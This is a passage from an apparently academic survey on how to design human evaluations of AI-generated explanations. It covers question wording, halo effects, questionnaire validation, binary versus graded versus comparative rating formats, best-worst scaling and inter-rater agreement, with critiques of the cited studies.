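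All six correlations are statistically significant, but even weak correlations can be significant with up to 3,750 ratings, and none of these is strong. Raters were therefore not simply judging grammar or relevance when they rated acceptability.

The order of the qualities is less certain than it looks in the table. The ratings are pooled from five sources, and CoS-E scored badly on both grammar and acceptability, so some of the correlation for grammar may only reflect how poor that dataset is. New information may look unimportant partly because raters couldn't agree on it. For GPT-3's explanations, Krippendorff's alpha on that question was 0.09 for CommonsenseQA and −0.01 for SNLI, and ratings that are mostly noise can't correlate strongly with anything. The correlation for amount of information is hard to interpret because the best answer is in the middle of the scale, and a rank correlation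 measures only a consistent upward or downward trend.

GPT-3 could often write an explanation that all three raters accepted, but usually not on its first attempt. All three accepted its first explanation for 46.3% of CommonsenseQA instances and 31.5% of SNLI instances. When the researchers had GPT-3 write four more explanations for each instance, at least one of the five won all three votes for 79.5% of CommonsenseQA instances and 51.2% of SNLI instances.

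The instructions for the CommonsenseQA version include a rule, marked as new, that an explanation is acceptable if at least part of it is acceptable and sufficient, even if the rest is nonsensical or rambling. Readers who see only the percentages would probably assume a stricter standard.

### When raters disagree with the answer

Suppose GPT-3 had answered "neutral" for the cooking pair and explained that the man may not have started cooking yet. This is a good reason for "neutral", but a rater who is sure the answer should be "entailment" may still give the explanation a low rating. The rating then measures the answer as well as the explanation.

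Wiegreffe and colleagues noticed this tendency in themselves but didn't measure how strong it is in crowdworkers. There is no obvious reason crowdworkers would resist it better. In a comparison of two models, it could make the more accurate model appear to give better explanations.

They gave GPT-3 the gold label and had it explain that answer, which let them use all 250 instances, including those GPT-3 would have got wrong. The ratings therefore measure only how well GPT-3 can argue for an answer it has been given. They also hid the other answer choices in CommonsenseQA, because some were as good as the official answer.

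Hiding the other choices may also have biased the ratings against ECQA, whose writers had to explain why the wrong choices are wrong. Raters who couldn't see those choices often judged that ECQA's explanations contained too much information.

Other studies, including *e-ViL*, dealt with the problem by collecting ratings only for instances that the model had answered correctly. Each explanation then accompanies the model's own answer, and raters seldom have reason to object to that answer. But this method excludes every instance the model got wrong, which for GPT-3 would have been about half the test set on both tasks. The remaining questions are also likely to be easier, and Wiegreffe and colleagues warn that this may make explanations look better than they are.

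Their data partly support the warning. On CommonsenseQA, support for the label averaged 0.7 (on a scale from −1 to 1) where GPT-3's prediction was correct and 0.3 where it was wrong. On SNLI, however, acceptability was slightly higher for the pairs GPT-3 got wrong (0.1) than for those it got right (−0.1). All of these explanations were for gold labels, so the ratings can't show how raters would have treated explanations of GPT-3's actual mistakes.

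Keeping only correct predictions causes a further problem when a study compares models, because each model answers different questions correctly. Schuff points out that researchers must test all explanation methods on the same data, or they can't tell whether a difference comes from the method or the data. They could compare models only on instances that every model gets right, but these would be fewer and easier still.

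Neither remedy covers cases where a model gives a wrong answer and a persuasive reason for it. To study these cases, researchers would have to show raters the model's own answers, including the wrong ones. They could first ask raters whether they agree with each answer, then report the explanation ratings separately for those who agree and those who don't.

### Neuron descriptions and the strongest activations

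The choice of what to show raters can cause an even bigger problem with neuron descriptions. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, note that perhaps the most common method is to show raters only inputs that strongly activate the neuron and ask whether the description fits them.

They illustrate the problem with a neuron in an image model and six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active only on the first three, so the correct description is "pet". Raters who see those three pictures will agree that "pet" fits all of them, but they will also agree, correctly, that "animal" does. Only the other three pictures could show that "animal" is too broad, and the raters never see them.

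If A is the set of inputs that strongly activate the neuron and D is the set of inputs that fit the description, two different proportions matter:

recall = |A ∩ D| / |A|

precision = |A ∩ D| / |D|

Here |A ∩ D| is the number of inputs in both sets. "Animal" has a recall of 3/3 = 1, because it fits every picture that activates the neuron, but a precision of only 3/6 = 0.5. "Dog" has a precision of 1 but a recall of 2/3. Raters who see only the strongest activations can measure only recall, however carefully the researcher words the question.

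Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring descriptions, on both language and image models. In one test, they took a correct description and doubled the number of inputs counted as fitting it by adding random ones. This imitates a description that is too broad, so a sensible score should fall. Recall fell for none of the neurons. A score that divides the number of inputs that both activate the neuron and fit the description by the number that do either fell for 99.8% of them, because it penalises descriptions that are too broad as well as those that are too narrow.

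Adding some random inputs to the strongest ones doesn't fully fix the problem. When half the sample came from the top 0.2% of activations and half was random, a correlation score fell in only about 60% of cases, compared with 99.9% when the whole sample was random. Many neurons are rarely active, so a small random sample may contain no input that fits the description without activating the neuron. For a neuron described as "words about preparing food", raters would need to see recipes or restaurant reviews on which its activation is low, if there are any, and the researcher may have to search for them.

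### One overall question or several specific ones

For ACORN, Brassard and colleagues drew on much the same ideas as the GPT-3 study but chose different questions. Five people rated each explanation on eight criteria.

| Criterion | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Supports | Which answer does it justify? | one of the answer choices, or none |
| Overall | How good is the explanation overall? | 1 to 5 stars |
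| Well-written | Is it coherent, grammatical and fluent? | yes, no |
| Related | Is it relevant to the question and answers? | yes, no |
| Factual | Are the stated facts generally true? | yes, no, not applicable |
| New information | How much new information supports the answer? | none, some, sufficient, ample |
| Unnecessary information | Are there any unnecessary statements? | yes, no |
| Contrastive | Does it clearly show the difference between the answers? | yes, no |

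The answers differ because the qualities do. An explanation that states no facts is neither true nor false, so the question about facts needs a "not applicable" option, whereas new information can be present in different amounts. (How many options to offer is a separate decision.)

Unlike the other seven ratings, the overall rating can capture anything useful that the researchers didn't think to ask about. Brassard and colleagues encouraged raters to consider it independently of the rest. An overall question is also quick to answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues' raters judged the acceptability of five explanations in 35 to 39 seconds, while the specific questions took about a minute for a single explanation.

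An overall rating doesn't show what is wrong with an explanation, though, and very different explanations can get similar scores. In ACORN, GPT-3.5's explanations of CommonsenseQA answers averaged 3.20 stars, and those from ECQA averaged 3.05. Raters judged 97% of GPT-3.5's explanations to be well written, compared with 57% of ECQA's. But they found that only about 1% of GPT-3.5's explanations showed the difference between the answers, compared with 96% of ECQA's.

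Researchers can also use specific ratings to work out what raters value, but the result depends on the questions. When Brassard and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the overall rating from the others, new information had by far the most predictive weight, at 58%. In the GPT-3 study, however, new information was the quality, out of six, that correlated most weakly with acceptability.

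The studies differed in their explanations, raters and statistics, any of which could explain this, but the wording of the questions is probably part of it. Wiegreffe and colleagues asked whether there was any new information, so even an irrelevant fact would earn a "yes". Brassard and colleagues asked how much new information there was to support the answer, which also covers relevance and sufficiency. Their question about relevance had no weight in the statistical model, probably because raters answered "yes" for 93% of explanations, which left little variation to predict with. Someone who compared the two studies by the names of their criteria would see a contradiction about what people value, but the results may differ largely because the questions did.

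### The halo effect

Asking several specific questions is only useful if raters judge each one independently. The halo effect, the tendency for one strong impression to influence every judgement, can prevent this. A rater who likes an explanation's confident tone may also mark it as true, complete and relevant without checking. A study with eight questions would then provide little more information than a single overall rating.

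A halo effect is hard to identify from ratings alone. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) analysed people's ratings of 30 scenarios with counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to be different for a model to give another result. People rated overall satisfaction and seven other qualities, such as feasibility, completeness, trust and fairness. Most of the average ratings rose and fell together across scenarios. A halo effect would produce this pattern, but so would explanations that really were good or bad in several ways at once.

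A better test is to change one quality and see whether ratings of the others change too. Brassard and colleagues came close to doing this. They had noticed that well-written explanations usually score well on everything else, and they didn't want fluency to become a shortcut. So they asked GPT-3.5 to improve only the fluency of 500 crowd-written explanations, and collected ratings of the rewritten versions as well.

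After rewriting, the share of CoS-E explanations that raters called well written rose from 34% to 72%, but the overall rating rose only from 1.89 to 2.06 stars. The share they considered relevant fell from 77% to 72%. For COPA-SSE, another crowd-written set, the share of well-written explanations rose from 45% to 82% and the overall rating from 2.38 to 2.81 stars. Ratings for factual accuracy also improved in both sets. This could be a halo effect, but raters may also have been unable to check garbled sentences until someone rewrote them.

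The comparison is rough because only some explanations in each set were rewritten, and the rewriting may have changed more than the style. Still, if fluency had strongly affected every judgement, the other ratings should have changed much more than they did. The 28 raters were hand-picked from about 700 applicants, so less careful raters might show a larger effect.

Wiegreffe and colleagues found a different sign that surface features matter. They trained a language model on crowdworkers' yes/no judgements to pick the most acceptable of GPT-3's five explanations. On CommonsenseQA, all three raters approved its choice for 59.9% of questions, compared with 30.6% for a random choice. A version given the explanations without the questions or answers still reached 47.3%, so much of what made an explanation acceptable could be detected from its text alone. This doesn't prove a halo effect, since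 an ungrammatical or false explanation may deserve rejection whatever the question.

Some precautions against one rating influencing another take little effort. Raters in the GPT-3 study judged grammar and truth before they saw the question, so their opinion of how well the explanation supported the answer couldn't influence those ratings. Collecting acceptability ratings in a separate run also helps, because raters then don't give an overall verdict right after rating six other qualities on the same page. The most thorough solution is to give each rating question to different people, but this requires more raters, and researchers can't see how one person weighs the qualities against each other.

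### Questionnaires and what it takes to validate one

A Likert item is a single question or statement with ordered answers, such as "This explanation is satisfying" with options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A Likert scale, strictly speaking, is the sum or mean of several items about the same quality, but papers often use the term more loosely. Wiegreffe and colleagues, for instance, describe their ratings as Likert-scale judgements, although most of their questions had only the answers "yes" and "no".

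Combining several items reduces the damage done when a rater misunderstands one of them. Combining items also affects the analysis. Answers to a single item have an order, but the step from 2 to 3 may not be the same size as the step from 4 to 5, which makes averages questionable. Schuff notes that researchers often treat scores from several items as if the steps were equal, and that statisticians have long argued about whether they should.

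The sum of a questionnaire's answers may not measure anything useful, so the questionnaire itself needs testing. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) describe how they tested their Explanation Satisfaction Scale. They define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel they understand the system being explained. They distinguish it from goodness, which independent researchers can judge from the explanation alone by checking whether it is clear and precise. A good explanation can still leave a user unsatisfied, because satisfaction depends on what the user already knows and wants to do.

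One group of researchers collected attributes such as understandability, completeness and usefulness from earlier work and turned them into nine draft items. One was "This explanation of how the [software, algorithm, tool] works has sufficient detail." They then asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable AI researchers whether each item was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction.

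This tests content validity, the extent to which the items cover what the questionnaire is meant to measure. The index runs from −1 to 1 and is above zero when more than half the experts approve of an item. It averaged 0.60 among computer scientists but 0.43 among those with a PhD. Hoffman and colleagues describe the agreement as reasonably high, although they cite 0.50 as the recommended minimum. They were also lenient in counting "useful" together with "essential".

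For one item, "This explanation of how the [software, algorithm, tool] works contains irrelevant details", agreement meant dissatisfaction, the reverse of all the others. Many of the experts found it confusing, and the researchers repeated their calculations without it. Reversed items help identify people who agree with everything, but people who are merely reading quickly can misread them.

The next test was internal consistency, or whether people who give a high answer to one item also tend to give high answers to the others. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure, is

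α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − (σ₁² + … + σₖ²)/σ_T²),

where k is the number of items, σᵢ² is the variance of the answers to item i and σ_T² is the variance of the total score. With two items that each have a variance of 1, the total has a variance of 4 if the answers always move together, and alpha is 1. If the answers are unrelated, the total has a variance of 2 and alpha is 0. (This alpha compares items, whereas Krippendorff's alpha compares raters.)

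The satisfaction scale had an alpha of 0.86, which Hoffman and colleagues call excellent. But a halo effect would also raise alpha, because raters who answer every item from one general impression give similar answers throughout. A high alpha shows that the items measure something in common, which could be satisfaction or just a liking for the writing style.

Finally, the researchers checked whether the scale could distinguish good explanations from bad ones. Experts wrote good explanations of how cruise control works, how computers predict hurricanes and how mobile phones find directions. The researchers wrote bad versions that were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors. Eight students and junior researchers from one of the institutes involved rated the explanations. The good versions averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00.

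This is a large difference, but with eight people it didn't reach the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.08). The reported F statistic, 0.455, doesn't match that p value, but 4.55 would, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the scale is valid, which is more than the test can support. The bad explanations had several faults, so the result doesn't show which faults people noticed. It also doesn't show whether people using the scale would give a low score to an explanation that is detailed and well written but wrong.

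A questionnaire that works in one setting may not work in another. Hoffman and colleagues intended theirs for people who had already used the system. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) likewise recommends measuring satisfaction while someone tries to understand a system or complete a task, and says that an explanation should increase trust only when the trust is justified. Shymanski et al. (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, treat satisfaction and comprehension as separate goals, since people can feel that they understand a system when they don't.

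A crowdworker who spends half a minute on the cooking pair hasn't used GPT-3 and has no goal beyond finishing the task, so the item "This explanation of how the [software, algorithm, tool] works is useful to my goals" would make little sense to them. To use the scale in such a study, a researcher would have to rewrite some items and test the new version on crowdworkers, with explanations like the ones they will rate.

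## Should the answer be yes or no, a grade, or a comparison?

After writing the question about the cooking pair, the researcher has to decide what kind of answer to ask for. Raters could say whether GPT-3's explanation is acceptable, grade it from 1 to 5, or choose between it and the crowdworker's explanation about oven mitts.

A yes/no question, or binary judgement, is quick to answer and gives a result that is easy to understand, such as "raters accepted 60% of the explanations". But a yes for a barely adequate explanation counts as much as a yes for an excellent one, and the answers don't show how good an explanation must be for each rater to accept it. Two raters might both find GPT-3's explanation mediocre, but one accepts it because it supports the answer and the other rejects it because it never mentions the meat. Their answers count as a disagreement even though they have the same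 opinion of the explanation.

Raters use the steps of a five-point scale differently. Some rarely give a 5, while others start at 5 and take off a point for each fault. If a strict rater sees mostly system A's explanations and a lenient one mostly system B's, B will look better even if the two systems' explanations are equally good. Giving every rater the same number of explanations from each system prevents this, but it doesn't make one rater's 3 mean the same as another's.

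### What a cut hides and what a mean hides

Researchers can turn grades into yes-or-no judgements afterwards by choosing a cutoff and counting every grade at or above it as a pass. The pass rate and the mean can then give different impressions of the same grades.

| Grades a system receives | Mean | Share graded 3 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| only 3s | 3 | 100% |
| half 3s, half 5s | 4 | 100% |
| half 1s, half 5s | 3 | 50% |

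Suppose system A's explanations all get 3s, while half of system B's get 3s and half get 5s. If ratings of 3 or higher count as a yes, the two systems score the same, although half of B's explanations are much better than any of A's. If B gets half 1s and half 5s instead, the two systems have the same mean, although half of B's explanations fail. In that case, B is better for someone who can discard bad explanations before anyone reads them, but A is probably better for someone who has to publish them all.

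When a paper reports only one pass rate, the choice of which answers count as a pass can decide which of two datasets looks better. In *e-ViL*, people judged whether human-written explanations from several datasets justified the answer, choosing "yes", "weak yes", "weak no" or "no". A full "yes" made up 55.1% of judgements for e-SNLI-VE, which replaces SNLI's premises with photographs, and 51.3% for VCR, a set of questions about film scenes. If "weak yes" also counts as a pass, VCR comes out ahead, with 87.9% to e-SNLI-VE's 82.8%.

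### The cost of splitting at the median

Splitting a scale also throws away statistical information. Suppose a researcher has a finely graded quality score X for each explanation and wants to relate it to another measurement Y, such as how quickly users find the model's mistakes. Both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is r. The researcher then splits X at its median and keeps only D, which is 1 for the better half of the explanations and −1 for the worse half. Since Y equals rX plus a part that has nothing to do with X, the remaining correlation is

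corr(D, Y) = r × E(DX) = r × E|X| = r × √(2/π) ≈ 0.80r,

where E stands for the average. (D has the same sign as X, so DX is just the size of X.)

The psychologist Jacob Cohen drew attention to this loss in 1983. The sample needed to detect a weak correlation r is roughly proportional to 1/r². Splitting the scores multiplies the correlation by about 0.80, and 0.80² is 0.64, so 100 split scores are about as useful for detecting the correlation as 64 unsplit ones.

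The loss grows as the cut moves away from the median. If 90% of the explanations pass, the same kind of calculation shows that the correlation falls to 0.58 of its original value, which is equivalent to discarding about two thirds of the sample. Pass rates that high occur, for example, on ACORN's question about relevance.

The calculation doesn't apply when the quality has only two states. Apart from a few borderline cases, a chain of thought either acknowledges a planted hint or leaves it out. If raters graded acknowledgement from 1 to 5, the middle grades would mostly record their uncertainty, and reducing the answers to yes or no would lose little. Five-point grades are also already less detailed than a continuous score, so splitting them into yes and no loses somewhat less than 36%.

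The calculation compares keeping a set of scores with splitting those same scores into two groups. People who know they have only two options may answer differently from people choosing among five, so the calculation doesn't show that researchers should never ask yes/no questions.

Several yes-or-no judgements of the same explanation can also recover some of the gradation that a single one loses. If three raters answer yes or no, the share of yeses can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. This works because raters have different standards. A mediocre explanation satisfies the lenient raters but not the strict ones, so its share of yeses falls in the middle. If all the raters had the same standard, they would all accept it or all reject it.

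### How many options can raters use?

Research on questionnaires gives some support for offering more than two or three options. In *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, Preston and Colman (2000) had 149 people, most of them students, rate a shop or restaurant they had visited. Each person answered the same five questions, on topics such as promptness of service, using 11 different scales. Ten scales had 2 to 11 options, and the last ran from 0 to 100. One to three weeks later, 129 of them filled in the whole questionnaire again.

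The correlation between the earlier and later answers was 0.88 with two options and 0.86 with three. It rose to 0.94 with eight or nine and fell to 0.90 on the scale from 0 to 100. The correlation was significantly lower with two options than with six to ten, but five options didn't differ significantly from any other number. Participants liked the ten-point scale best.

Preston and Colman also tested validity by correlating the total of the five answers with a separate overall rating. The correlations ranged from 0.82 with three options to 0.89 with nine, and none of the differences was significant. Adding up five answers helped the short scales, because even two-option answers then give a total with six possible values. But the overall rating ran from 0 to 100, which favoured the longer scales because they resembled it more.

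The gain in stability may not carry over to ratings of explanations. Preston and Colman compared each person's answers with those the same person gave a few weeks later. Someone who never gives top marks will probably not give them the second time either, which raises the correlation between the two sets of answers. When different people rate different explanations, the same habit adds error. The participants were also judging a place they knew, whereas a crowdworker may have half a minute to judge an unfamiliar text. The older studies that Preston and Colman review also disagree, recommending anything from two options to more than 20.

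Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, studied texts closer to model explanations. They had crowdworkers grade computer-written summaries of news articles for fluency, redundancy and overall quality. Raters varied more with five levels than with three, so the researchers used three. They report this in a single sentence without figures, and part of the difference may come from the wider scale, since two raters can be four points apart on a scale from 1 to 5 but only two apart on a scale from 1 to 3. They don't say whether they corrected for this.

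Elsewhere they use a measure that doesn't depend on the length of the scale:

γ = σ_a² / σ_f²

Here σ_a² is the variance between raters who judge the same summary, and σ_f² is the variance between the summaries' true average scores. On the three-level scale, γ was 0.61 for redundancy, 1.00 for overall quality and 1.23 for fluency. A value of 1 means that raters differ about one summary as much as the summaries differ from one another, so the ratings were still very noisy with only three levels.

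Chaganty and colleagues got much less noise by dropping grades. They asked workers to correct each summary and measured how much the workers changed it, which brought γ down to 0.36. A researcher could try the same with the cooking pair by having raters rewrite GPT-3's sentence until it justified "entailment". The amount of editing doesn't measure the same quality as a grade, though, because a false explanation may need only the word "not", while a true but clumsy one may need a complete rewrite.

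Correcting a summary also cost about $0.40, compared with $0.15 for grading it. With one judgement per summary, the sample needed to estimate a system's average is proportional to 1 + γ. By this formula, estimating an average took about a third fewer corrections than grades, but each correction cost nearly three times as much, so grading was still cheaper.

Some scales ask for distinctions that raters can't make reliably. In *Generating Fact Checking Explanations*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) asked people to infer fact-checkers' verdicts on political claims from explanations with the verdict removed. The raters chose once between two labels, true and false, and once among the six used by the fact-checking site PolitiFact: true, mostly true, half true, barely true, false and "pants on fire". Two people judged each explanation.

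The raters struggled to tell the six labels apart. Kappa was between 0.27 and 0.40 with two labels and between 0.20 and 0.33 with six, depending on where the explanations came from. The drop is real but probably overstated, because this version of kappa ignores the order of the labels. If one rater answers "true", an answer of "mostly true" from the other counts as much disagreement as "pants on fire".

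Using six labels instead of two didn't change the study's main result either. Explanations by professional fact-checkers most often led both raters to the correct verdict, in 40% of cases with two labels and 21% with six. Explanations by two computer systems ranked behind them, in the same order in both formats. With only 40 claims, small differences between the sources would have been hard to see in any format.

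### Does a coarser scale bring better agreement?

*ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans* (Huang, Kwak and colleagues, 2024) seems to offer direct evidence about how many options to give raters. The study used 300 human-written explanations, 100 each from e-SNLI, LIAR-PLUS (verdicts on political claims) and Latent Hatred (reasons why a post is implicitly hateful). Trained research assistants, hired after crowdworkers had agreed poorly with one another, rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for informativeness and clarity. GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, rated the same explanations. The researchers conclude that the model's ratings match people's better on coarse scales than on fine ones.

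However, the researchers collected all the ratings in this part of the study on a scale from 1 to 7 and grouped them afterwards, rather than asking questions with two or three options. For the two-class version, they counted scores below 4 as low and the rest as high. For the three-class version, they divided the scale at 3 and 5. Grouping makes agreement easier whatever the raters think. If a person gives an explanation 7 and the model gives it 5, the two-class version counts them as agreeing because both scores are high. The result therefore can't show whether people or models would answer a yes/no question more consistently than a seven-point one.

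Most explanations also ended up in the high class, so a program that always answered "high" would do very well. Huang and colleagues report the model's gain over a baseline that always gives the most common answer. The table shows this gain in brackets after the model's F1 score, a measure of correct classification that runs from 0 to 1.

| Dataset and quality | Two classes | Three classes | Seven classes |
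|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, informativeness | 0.88 (+0.28) | 0.64 (+0.34) | 0.36 (+0.26) |
| e-SNLI, clarity | 0.85 (+0.18) | 0.77 (+0.34) | 0.51 (+0.35) |
| LIAR-PLUS, informativeness | 0.97 (+0.09) | 0.84 (+0.07) | 0.53 (+0.21) |
| LIAR-PLUS, clarity | 1.00 (+0.09) | 0.90 (+0.06) | 0.58 (+0.08) |
| Latent Hatred, informativeness | 0.97 (+0.01) | 0.87 (+0.13) | 0.58 (+0.30) |
| Latent Hatred, clarity | 0.95 (−0.01) | 0.81 (+0.10) | 0.46 (+0.23) |

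On Latent Hatred, the model scored 0.97 and 0.95 with two classes, which was no better than a program that never reads the explanations. Across all six rows, the average score falls from 0.94 with two classes to 0.50 with seven, while the average gain over the baseline rises from 0.11 to 0.24. The gains aren't a fair comparison either, because a baseline of 0.96 leaves almost no room for improvement, but they still undermine the claim that the model performed best on the coarse scale.

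A proper test would ask all raters the same question about the same explanations, but randomly assign them to answer with two, three or seven options. It would then compare how closely the raters in each group agreed and how well their answers predicted another outcome of interest.

### Four options without a middle

The format in *e-ViL* is a compromise between a binary judgement and a grade. The question is "Given the image and the question/hypothesis, does the explanation justify the answer?" and each of the four answers has a score:

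| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| no | 0 |
| weak no | 1/3 |
| weak yes | 2/3 |
| yes | 1 |

The scale has no neutral option, so raters have to choose a side, but they can still show that they aren't sure. The answers are ordinary words, which probably makes them easier to use consistently than numbers alone. Three people rate each explanation, and its score is the average of their ratings.

Averaging these scores assumes that the steps between answers are equal, which is as questionable here as for any single Likert item. Statistical models for ordered answers can avoid this assumption. It affects the comparison of e-SNLI-VE and VCR. With the official scores, VCR is slightly ahead, at 77.3 out of 100 compared with 76.2. The published percentages show that VCR stays ahead only if a "weak yes" is worth more than about half a "yes".

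Other parts of the design make the grades more comparable. Raters first answer the question about the picture themselves, and the researchers ignore their rating if they get it wrong. Raters then judge two explanations, one by a model and one by a person, without knowing which is which. The human-written one gives every rater a similar reference point, whichever model they are judging, although nobody asks them to compare the two. Raters also mark an explanation's main faults, which can explain a low score. They marked 31% of the models' explanations for VCR as failing to justify the answer sufficiently, compared with 15% for VQA-X, a dataset of simpler questions about photographs.

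### Choosing between explanations

Raters who choose the better of two explanations don't need to agree on what a grade of 3 means. A strict rater and a lenient one can still prefer the same explanation. Comparisons can also reveal differences too small to change a grade.

A comparison can't show whether either explanation is good. For example, GPT-3's easy win over the fragments in CoS-E is weak evidence that its explanations are good. A comparison also doesn't show how large each win is. A system that is slightly better on six instances out of ten and produces nonsense on the other four still wins 60% of the time.

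Asking people to compare explanations doesn't guarantee agreement either. Atanasova and colleagues had three people rank three explanations of the same verdict, with ties allowed. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.32 for overall quality, 0.26 for coverage of the important points, 0.18 for lack of redundancy and −0.1 for lack of contradiction. The raters disagreed partly because they used ties differently. On contradiction, one person tied nearly everything for first place, giving the three sources average ranks of 1.03, 1.13 and 1.18, while another person's average ranks ran from 1.63 to 2.18. Forbidding ties would remove this difference but would force people to invent preferences.

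Huang and colleagues tested how well comparisons agreed with grades. The research assistants saw two explanations and said which was more informative, or that they were equal. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the order of the earlier seven-point ratings. For e-SNLI, the F1 score was only 0.32 for explanations rated one point apart, and still only 0.50 for those rated six points apart. For LIAR-PLUS, it rose from 0.52 to 0.97 over the same range.

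A one-point difference on the seven-point scale was therefore a poor guide to which explanation people would choose. The problem could lie in the ratings or in the comparisons. Answering "equal" counted as a mistake whenever the earlier scores differed, even if they differed by only one point and the rater had good reason to see no difference. The two explanations also came from different instances, so a rater might have to compare a reason about cooking with one about cricket. Choosing between two explanations of the same answer, as in the GPT-3 study, is a much more natural task.

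### Best-worst scaling

Comparing every pair soon becomes impractical, because N explanations make N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which is 4,950 for a hundred explanations. Best-worst scaling needs far fewer answers. The rater sees a set of items, typically four, and picks the best and the worst. *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017), which used the method to score the strength of emotion in tweets, gives the example of a set A, B, C and D. If A is the best and D the worst, then A beats B, C and D, and B and C beat D. The two choices give the order of five of the six pairs, leaving only the order of B and C unknown.

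The score of item i is

s(i) = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown,

which runs from −1 to 1. An explanation that appears in eight sets and is the best in five and the worst in one scores (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5. According to *You are an expert annotator* (2024), between 1.5N and 2N answers are enough for reliable scores. For 300 explanations, that would be 450 to 600 sets of four, with each explanation in six to eight of them.

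*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) compared best-worst scaling with ordinary ratings of how positive or negative words and phrases are. It measured split-half reliability by randomly dividing the answers into two halves, computing scores from each half and correlating them. With about 32,000 answers in each half, the correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for the rating scale. The difference is statistically significant, but both methods were very reliable with that much data. The advantage of best-worst scaling was especially clear for phrases with more complex language, which is mildly encouraging for using it on explanations.

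The usual measures of agreement between raters don't suit answers that pick the best item from a set. *Word Affect Intensities* (2017) points out that if two of the items are nearly equal, some raters will choose one as the best and some the other. The two items then get similar scores, as they should, even though the raters disagreed. Split-half reliability avoids the problem because it tests whether the final scores are repeatable.

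These studies used words, phrases and tweets, which are quicker to read than explanations. If all four explanations in a set are for the cooking pair, the choice is easy, but the scores apply only to those four. To put explanations of different instances on one scale, the researcher has to mix instances within a set. Raters then have to read four sentence pairs as well, and decide whether a reason about meat is better than one about a photographer. The scores are also relative to the collection, so adding a hundred terrible explanations would raise the scores of all the others without improving any of them.

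### From a grade and a reason to a score out of 100

Two people can agree on a grade but not on the reasons for it, or the reverse. Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried to use raters' reasons to refine their grades in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*. Their crowdworkers judged answers to questions about news articles, but the method would also work for judging explanations. Each rater chose one of four labels (complete, missing minor information, missing major information, missing all information), listed the sentences from the article that the answer should have used, and wrote a short reason for their judgement.

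GPT-4 then produced a score from 0 to 100 using the article, the label, the list, the reason and a rubric that set how many points to deduct for each kind of fault. The deduction was 5 to 30 points for missing minor details, for example, and at least 40 for missing a major part of the information. GPT-4 didn't rescore the two extreme labels, because the reasons given for them rarely contained any nuance. Two raters who both chose "missing major" could now have different scores if they had different gaps in mind.

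To test GPT-4's scores, three experts applied the same rubric by hand to 145 judgements. GPT-4's scores differed from the experts' average by 8.1 points, compared with 10.1 points for a fixed conversion of the four labels to 100, 70, 30 and 0. Without the rubric, GPT-4's error was 12.9 points, worse than the fixed conversion.

Nearly all of the improvement came from finding better values for the labels "missing minor" and "missing major", not from distinguishing between individual reasons. When the researchers replaced each score with GPT-4's average for that label, the error was 8.4 points, only slightly worse than the 8.1 with individual scores. Within "missing major", the experts' scores hardly correlated with one another, which suggests that GPT-4 had little fine detail to recover.

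Agreement between raters stayed about the same, with a rank correlation of 0.33 before the conversion and 0.32 after it. Wadhwa and colleagues present this as a success because they wanted finer scores without erasing real differences of opinion. It also means the 0-to-100 scale made the ratings look more precise without making them more consistent. The conversion also lets researchers change the rubric after collecting the ratings. If they decide that a missing name is a serious fault, they can rescore the old judgements instead of paying for new ones.

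### Which format suits which question

The best format depends on what the researcher wants to find out.

| What the researcher wants to know | Suitable format | Result to report |
|---|---|---|
| Does the chain of thought acknowledge the planted hint? | yes or no | share of yeses |
| How many explanations are good enough to publish? | yes or no, with a written standard | share that pass |
| How well do the explanations justify the answers? | four to seven steps, each with a description | share for each step, and the mean |
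| Which of two systems gives better explanations? | choice between two explanations of the same instance, with ties | wins, losses and ties |
| How do many short texts, such as neuron descriptions, rank on one quality? | best-worst scaling | scores and their split-half reliability |
| Why do some explanations get low grades? | a grade with a written reason or a list of faults | grades and the most common faults |

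A scale of four to seven steps is reasonable for rating explanations, though nobody has shown that it's the right range. Scales with two or three steps did worst in the questionnaire research, and raters of summaries and fact-checks had trouble with fine distinctions. The descriptions of the steps probably matter more than adding or removing one step.

A researcher who can't decide between a grade and a binary judgement should usually collect the grade, because grades can be turned into passes and failures later but not the other way round. The researcher should set the pass mark before anyone sees the results. Otherwise they may be tempted to choose one that favours their preferred system, and the example of e-SNLI-VE and VCR shows that such a pass mark may well exist. Publishing the number of answers at each grade lets readers try other pass marks.

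Researchers can also combine formats to make up for the weaknesses of each. After choosing between two explanations of the cooking pair, a rater could say whether the better one is good enough to justify "entailment". This takes a few extra seconds, and the researcher learns whether the preferred explanation was good or just better than the other.

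## What does agreement between raters show?

Two of three raters preferred GPT-3's explanation of the cooking pair to the crowdworker's. The third may have made a mistake or had different taste, and one instance isn't enough to tell which. With hundreds of instances, researchers can calculate how often raters agree and how often they would agree by chance. Comparing the two gives a measure of reliability, but it depends on the answer options, the mix of explanations and the choice of statistic as well as on the raters.

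### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of explanations to which two raters give the same answer. With three or more raters, researchers can report either the share of explanations on which all raters agree or the share of rater pairs that agree, and the two figures can differ widely. When Wiegreffe and colleagues had three people judge the acceptability of each of 1,250 explanations for CommonsenseQA, all three gave the same answer for 55.6% of the explanations, but 70.4% of pairs agreed.

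Percentage agreement also depends on the number of options. Two people who toss coins agree on half of all yes/no questions, while two who pick at random from five grades agree 20% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

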